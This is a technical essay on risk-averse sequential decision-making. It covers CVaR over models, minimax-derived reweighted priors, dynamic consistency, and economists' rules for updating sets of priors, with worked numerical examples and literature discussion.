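Suppose that there are finitely many models, actions, observations and steps, and so finitely many deterministic plans, and that the agent may choose among these plans at random. The return of a randomised plan under each model is the average of the returns of the plans it mixes. The sum is therefore linear in the plan's probabilities and linear in q, and the permitted weights q form the same convex set for every plan. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, swapping the maximum and the minimum then doesn't change the value.

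Let v be that value, π* the plan that solves the original problem, and q* the weights that solve the swapped one. The expected return of π* is at least v under every permitted q, including q*. No plan has an expected return above v under q*, because q* minimises the best plan's expected return. So π* has an expected return of exactly v under q*, the highest of any plan. An agent that starts with q* as its prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and maximises expected return therefore has no reason to leave π* after any observation to which q* gives positive probability.

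In the four-model example at α = 0.5, the weights q* are (½, ½, 0, 0). After bad news, A and B each have probability ½, so the gamble is worth 25 and the safe action 20, and the agent gambles as planned. A re-planning agent has the same posterior but plays safe because it applies CVaR again. The first agent does not reapply CVaR, because its reweighted prior already includes all the caution required by the original criterion.

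The method also handles the two versions of the noisy-signal example, which no rule based only on the threshold, the reward so far and the ordinary posterior could distinguish. In the version where the agent bets on whichever model the signal indicates, equal weights are a valid q*. After a signal for the first model, the bet is then worth 90 and the safe action 60. In the version where the opposite signal brings 400 or nothing, q* puts all its weight on the second model. After a signal for the first model, the bet is then worth nothing, so the agent takes the safe 60.

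The argument requires randomised plans. Suppose two models are equally likely, α is 0.5, and the agent receives no signal. It can take a safe 40 or bet on either model, and a bet pays 100 if that model is true and 0 otherwise. The safe 40 is the best deterministic plan under CVaR over models, because each bet returns 0 under one of the models. But under any prior, at least one bet has an expected return of 50 or more, so no prior makes the safe action optimal. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between the bets, its expected return is 50 under both models. This plan is optimal under CVaR over models, and it also maximises expected return under the prior (½, ½).

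Randomising helps here only because CVaR over models averages over chance within each model before it measures risk. For the CVaR of the total return, the adversary reweights individual outcomes, including those of the coin, so randomising never helps. In the hedge example from the discussion of risk levels, the risk-level equation gave about 23.3, although the best deterministic plan scored 22.5. If the agent gambles after bad news with probability two-thirds and otherwise plays safe, its expected return is about 6.7 under A and 40 under each other model. Its CVaR over models is 23.3, so the equation's value is correct for this criterion. Under the CVaR of the total return, the same randomised plan scores only 20.

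To find q*, the agent can solve the ordinary Bayes-adaptive problem for a trial q, move q towards the models on which the resulting plan does badly, and repeat. The best expected return is a convex function of q, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Each trial still requires solving a full planning problem over belief states.

### Zero weights, ties and percentiles

In the four-model example, the agent cannot update the prior (½, ½, 0, 0) after good news, because Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. This prior gives C and D no weight, so the agent's expected return is the same even if it throws away everything it earns under those models.

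The gap is more dangerous when C and D return 10. The reweighted prior is then (0, 0, ½, ½), which gives bad news zero probability. If the agent responds to bad news by going back to its ordinary posterior and maximising expected return, it will gamble, and the CVaR of its plan will be 5 instead of 10. The agent therefore needs the initial plan itself at observations that have zero probability under the reweighted prior.

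A blend of expectation and CVaR avoids the difficulty because every model keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability. With λ = 0.9 and C and D still returning 10, the reweighted prior is about (0.038, 0.025, 0.469, 0.469). After bad news, the agent assigns probability 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so the gamble and the safe action are each worth 20. The best plan is to choose between them with equal probability.

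When actions tie, the agent has to randomize between them with the probabilities the initial plan specifies. In the hedge example, the posterior is also 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the gamble and the safe action again tie at 20. An agent that always chose the same one would reduce its initial CVaR from 23.3 to 20, and it could not detect this loss from its posterior.

The coin creates a further problem for a re-planning agent. In the example with two bets and a safe 40, suppose the coin selects the first model. The chosen bet now has a CVaR of 0, and another toss has a CVaR of 50, so the agent tosses again. If tosses are free and there is no deadline, it never bets. An agent with the reweighted prior values both bets at 50, so it has no reason to toss again after the first toss.

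The derivation does not carry over directly to the percentile criterion, because a mixture of two plans can score lower than either. With three equally likely models and ε = 0.4, a guarantee must hold under at least two models. A plan that returns 100, 100 and 0 under the three models scores 100, as does a plan that returns 0, 100 and 100. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives expected returns of 50, 100 and 50, which score 50. By contrast, under CVaR over models, a mixture always scores at least the weighted average of its plans' scores.

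Part of the argument still works for the percentile objective. Let S be the set of models under which the best randomised plan meets its guarantee. No plan can have a higher worst case over S, because it would then have a higher percentile too. The minimax theorem therefore gives a prior on S under which the plan is optimal in expectation. However, the agent must first find S, which changes with the plan, and the resulting prior can be alarming. In the four-model example at ε = 0.25, the prior puts all its probability on B, so after bad news the agent gambles as though A were impossible. The CVaR prior, by contrast, doubles A's weight.

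### Choosing which priors to update

Economists use the term "maxmin expected utility" for the worst case over a set of priors. CVaR over models is the special case where the set consists of all permitted reweightings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the usual way to update such a set, which is to drop every prior that gave the evidence zero probability and apply Bayes' rule to the rest. After bad news in the four-model example, the updated set contains every possible division of probability between A and B. The worst division puts all the probability on A, so the agent plays safe.

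Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, proposed updating only some of the priors. They require that, if the agent chose a plan at the outset, the plan is still at least as good after the observation as any feasible alternative that would have had the same results had the observation been different. They prove that an update by Bayes' rule meets this requirement exactly when the agent builds it as follows:

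1. Find a prior in the set under which the original plan is at least as good as each of those alternatives, and update it.
2. Add the updates of any other priors in the set, provided that the plan's expected return after the observation is no lower under them, and keep the resulting set convex.

The reweighted prior q* qualifies for the first step, and the simplest rule of this kind updates q* alone. The theorem covers only observations to which every prior in the set gives positive probability, so it does not apply to the four-model example at α = 0.5, but it does at α = 0.6. The original plan is still to gamble, and a prior supports gambling if it gives B a probability of at least 0.4 after bad news. Updating q* on bad news gives B a probability of 0.5, so the agent strictly prefers to gamble. The most cautious rule keeps all posteriors that give B a probability between 0.4 and 1. The agent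 then values the gamble at 20, the same as the safe action, and is indifferent between them.

This protects little beyond the chosen plan. Hanany and Klibanoff show that no rule in a broad class can also preserve the ranking of all feasible plans that agree with the chosen one elsewhere, or always prevent a strict preference for the chosen plan from becoming indifference.

The set that the agent updates also has to depend on its options. Hanany and Klibanoff show this with a version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn, with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent considers probabilities of red from 1/4 to 5/12. It can bet 1 on black or 1 on red, and it will learn whether the ball is yellow before it chooses. If yellow pays nothing, it plans to bet on black, which has a known probability of 1/3. If yellow pays 1 regardless of the bet, it plans to bet on red, because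 red and yellow together have a known probability of 2/3.

When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the remaining choice is the same in both problems. If it updates every prior, the probability of black ranges from 4/9 to 4/7, so it bets on black in both problems and breaks its plan for the second. To keep both plans, it can retain only the probabilities of at least 1/2 in the first problem and those of at most 1/2 in the second. A single posterior of exactly 1/2 would work for both. But if the agent can also take a guaranteed payoff of 19/36 when the ball is not yellow, no single posterior works, because the probability of black must be at least 19/36 in the first problem and at most 17/36 in the second.

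Hanany and Klibanoff (2009) extended the approach to other ambiguity-averse criteria, including the smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji. For the smooth model, a short calculation gives a suitable reweighted prior. If π* is optimal, a small shift towards any other plan cannot raise the score Σ p(i) · φ(ρ(π, i)). It follows that π* maximises expected return under weights proportional to

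p(i) · φ′(ρ(π*, i))

For the entropic measure over models, these weights are p(i) · exp(−β · ρ(π*, i)), which are positive whenever p(i) is positive. In the noisy-signal example, the original plan returns 90 under both models, so the weights stay equal and the agent follows the signal.

All these rules require the agent to know its original options or plan. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms for the maxmin case and describes them as easy to implement despite this dependence.

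### An opponent who moves before or after the signal

Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, model a cautious agent's decision as a game against a bookie who picks a distribution from the agent's set. The agent's choices reverse, and it seems inconsistent over time, because it is playing a different game, against a bookie who has different information when he picks. Grünwald and Halpern characterise when the best strategy amounts to conditioning on the evidence and when it amounts to ignoring it, and they emphasise the role of rectangularity.

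In the noisy-signal example, a bookie who moves before the signal must choose one pair of weights for both signals. An agent that follows the signal earns 90 whatever weights he chooses. A bookie who moves after the signal can make the signal wrong every time, as in the model that rectangularity adds to the set, so the agent's best choice is the safe 60.

The model is fixed before the signal arrives, so only the first game matches the example. The second would fit if a rival could see the signal and then choose the model. Re-planning with α below 0.25 protects the agent against such a rival even when there is none.

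### Counting value from histories that did not occur

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents with sets of hypotheses, offers another update that keeps the initial plan. The agent retains every prior in its set. For each one it also records how much its plan would have earned in the histories that the observation has excluded. For a set of reweightings q, the score of an action a after signal s is, apart from a rescaling that does not affect the ranking,

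min over q of Σ q(i) · [ P_i(s) · r(a, i, s) + G(i) ]

Under model i, P_i(s) is the probability of signal s, r(a, i, s) is the return of action a after that signal, and G(i) is the contribution of all other signals to the plan's return.

After bad news in the four-model example, G is 0 for A and B and 100 for C and D. The gamble scores 25 and the safe action scores 20, the same as before the signal. If C and D return 10, the gamble scores 5 and the safe action scores 10, so the agent takes the safe action. The method therefore works when the reweighted prior assigns bad news zero probability. It also finds the right coin in the hedge example if the agent compares randomised actions.

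To re-optimise CVaR over models and stay with its plan, an agent must also store the number G(i) for each model i. The update does not remove the indifference after good news.

### What each agent gives up

Economists use "consequentialism" for the principle that excluded outcomes should not count. Hanany and Klibanoff cite results showing that, under standard assumptions, consequentialism, dynamic consistency and reduction together imply expected utility and Bayes' rule. Reduction means that only the plan's result in each possible scenario matters, not the order in which the agent learns things. A cautious agent that departs from expected utility has to give up at least one of these three conditions.

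| Agent | Keeps its initial plan | Ignores excluded outcomes | Disregards the timing of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected return | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Re-plans with static CVaR | No | Yes | Yes |
| Updates the reweighted prior | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uses nested CVaR | Yes | Yes | No |

The economist Peter Hammond took consequentialism as a basic principle of rational choice and argued that it leads to expected utility. On his view, the table is a reason to abandon CVaR. Others accept consequentialism without drawing that conclusion. In *Updating uncertainty-averse preferences*, for example, Li derives an update rule that satisfies consequentialism for a broad class of ambiguity-averse criteria.

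The economist Mark Machina rejected the principle for anyone who departs from expected utility, because such a person's evaluation of one outcome depends on what else could have happened. Discarding the outcomes that the evidence has excluded would treat the person's preferences as separable, which they never were. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that an agent can make its later choices consistent by letting its earlier ones guide them, so a plan may bind the agent even though nothing external enforces it.

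The noisy-signal example is the best case for Machina and McClennen. Suppose a company has 1,000 branches in the same market, and each receives an independent signal and must act before the branches can share their signals. If all of them follow their signals, about 900 are right, and the average return is about 90 under either model. If every branch re-plans with α = 0.2, they all take 60. Other branches actually earn close to what a given branch would have earned after the opposite signal. The argument is weaker for a single decision, because no other branch makes up for a wrong signal.

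Consequentialism looks stronger in Aryal and Stauber's game, where player 2 is 95% sure of R. Playing M earns 1 more than N after R but 101 less after L. Player 2 first plans to play M because the worst case for the other 5% is O. Once O is ruled out, the worst case is L, which favors N.

The reweighted prior in this game puts 95% on R and 5% on O. When player 2 updates it, R becomes certain and L gets no weight. The only reason to disregard L is that O was slightly worse before the game. Even under Hanany and Klibanoff's most cautious rule, player 2 can keep only priors that give L a probability of at most 1/102, or about 1%. To stick to the plan, player 2 therefore accepts a worst case of 95.95 when N would guarantee 100.

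The two examples involve different kinds of excluded outcome. With the noisy signal, the plan's other outcomes belong to models that are still possible, and an agent that ignores them lowers its return under each of those models. In Aryal and Stauber's game, the outcome O no longer affects what the player can earn. An agent could reasonably consider the first kind and ignore the second, but static CVaR over models treats both kinds alike, so an agent that preserves its initial plan has to consider both.

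### Sunk costs and beliefs

Al-Najjar and Weinstein use the conflict to argue against ambiguity aversion. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), they argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as sensitivity to sunk costs or a wish to avoid information. An earlier version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), works through the examples.

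One example uses Ellsberg's urn with prizes of 10. A maxmin agent can pay a fee to raise the payoff for a yellow ball from 0 to 10. Whether or not it pays, it then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if not, bets on black or red. If the fee is 3, the agent pays it and plans to bet on red. If the fee is above 10/3, the agent doesn't pay and plans to bet on black. An agent that sticks to its plans therefore makes different bets in two situations that differ only in money already spent.

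The same thing happens with CVaR. In the four-model example with C and D returning 10, suppose the agent can pay 3 for insurance that raises those returns to 100. The insured agent plans to gamble after bad news, which gives a CVaR of 22. The uninsured agent's best plan is to play safe, which gives a CVaR of only 10. After bad news the insurance is worthless, and both agents have the same posterior and the same two actions, but the insured agent gambles and the uninsured one plays safe.

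A defender can correctly say that the insured agent is completing a plan that is better by the original criterion. That is a good reason if the agent answers to someone who judges whole plans, such as a regulator who set the CVaR limit in advance. It doesn't apply to someone who cares only about the final return in the situation that has arisen, so the sunk-cost objection succeeds for them.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that Hanany and Klibanoff's agents change their beliefs for reasons unrelated to evidence. They argue that an agent should not believe one thing after investing and another after not investing if its information is the same. An agent that uses CVaR over models can avoid most of this criticism by keeping two sets of probabilities. In the hedge example, it should make forecasts with its ordinary posterior after bad news, which is one half for A, and use the 0.6 from the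 reweighted prior only to choose actions. Its beliefs then respond only to evidence, but its actions still depend on returns under C and D.

They add that the rule amounts to forming the best plan and sticking to it. An ordinary Bayesian can wait and work out the best action only for the evidence that arrives, which may take far less work than planning for everything. This criticism is fair about the work of finding q*, but an agent that has q* can plan from its current belief state like any other Bayesian, except where actions tie or the evidence had zero weight.

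A sophisticated agent avoids both sunk-cost effects and altered beliefs. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say the economist Marciano Siniscalchi advocates this approach. They object that such an agent may pay to remain ignorant, much as it would pay for a device that forced it to gamble after bad news. They accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes, because the craving is physical. But they argue that an agent constructs its own way of handling uncertainty, so it should change that instead of avoiding evidence.

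Updating the reweighted prior is one such change. An agent that will carry out its plan can always plan to ignore a free signal, so the signal cannot lower the best CVaR it can achieve. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would prefer the agent to give up ambiguity aversion. They think Ellsberg's choices come from a rule of thumb that works when an opponent can manipulate the odds but that people misapply to an urn nobody controls. In their later *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledge that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. Caution may therefore still be reasonable when the prior over models is a guess.

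### Time consistency as a minimal requirement

Osogami and Morimura call time consistency a minimal requirement for rational decisions when an agent solves its problem at several points in time. They support this with the example of a traveller who takes a longer route to the same place whatever the traffic. The agent that pays for a gamble and then declines it makes the same kind of mistake.

These examples show that an agent should not combine an inconsistent criterion with naive re-planning, but they do not show that the criterion is irrational on its own. An agent can solve the static CVaR problem over models only once, at the start, to find q*. It then pays for the gamble and takes it, as the committed agent does, and no other available plan has higher returns under every model.

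Some reversals do not lead to a sure loss. In the four-model example without a fee, switching to the safe action helps under A and hurts under B. The case for time consistency then has to rest on the claim that the initial criterion should govern later choices, which a consequentialist disputes.
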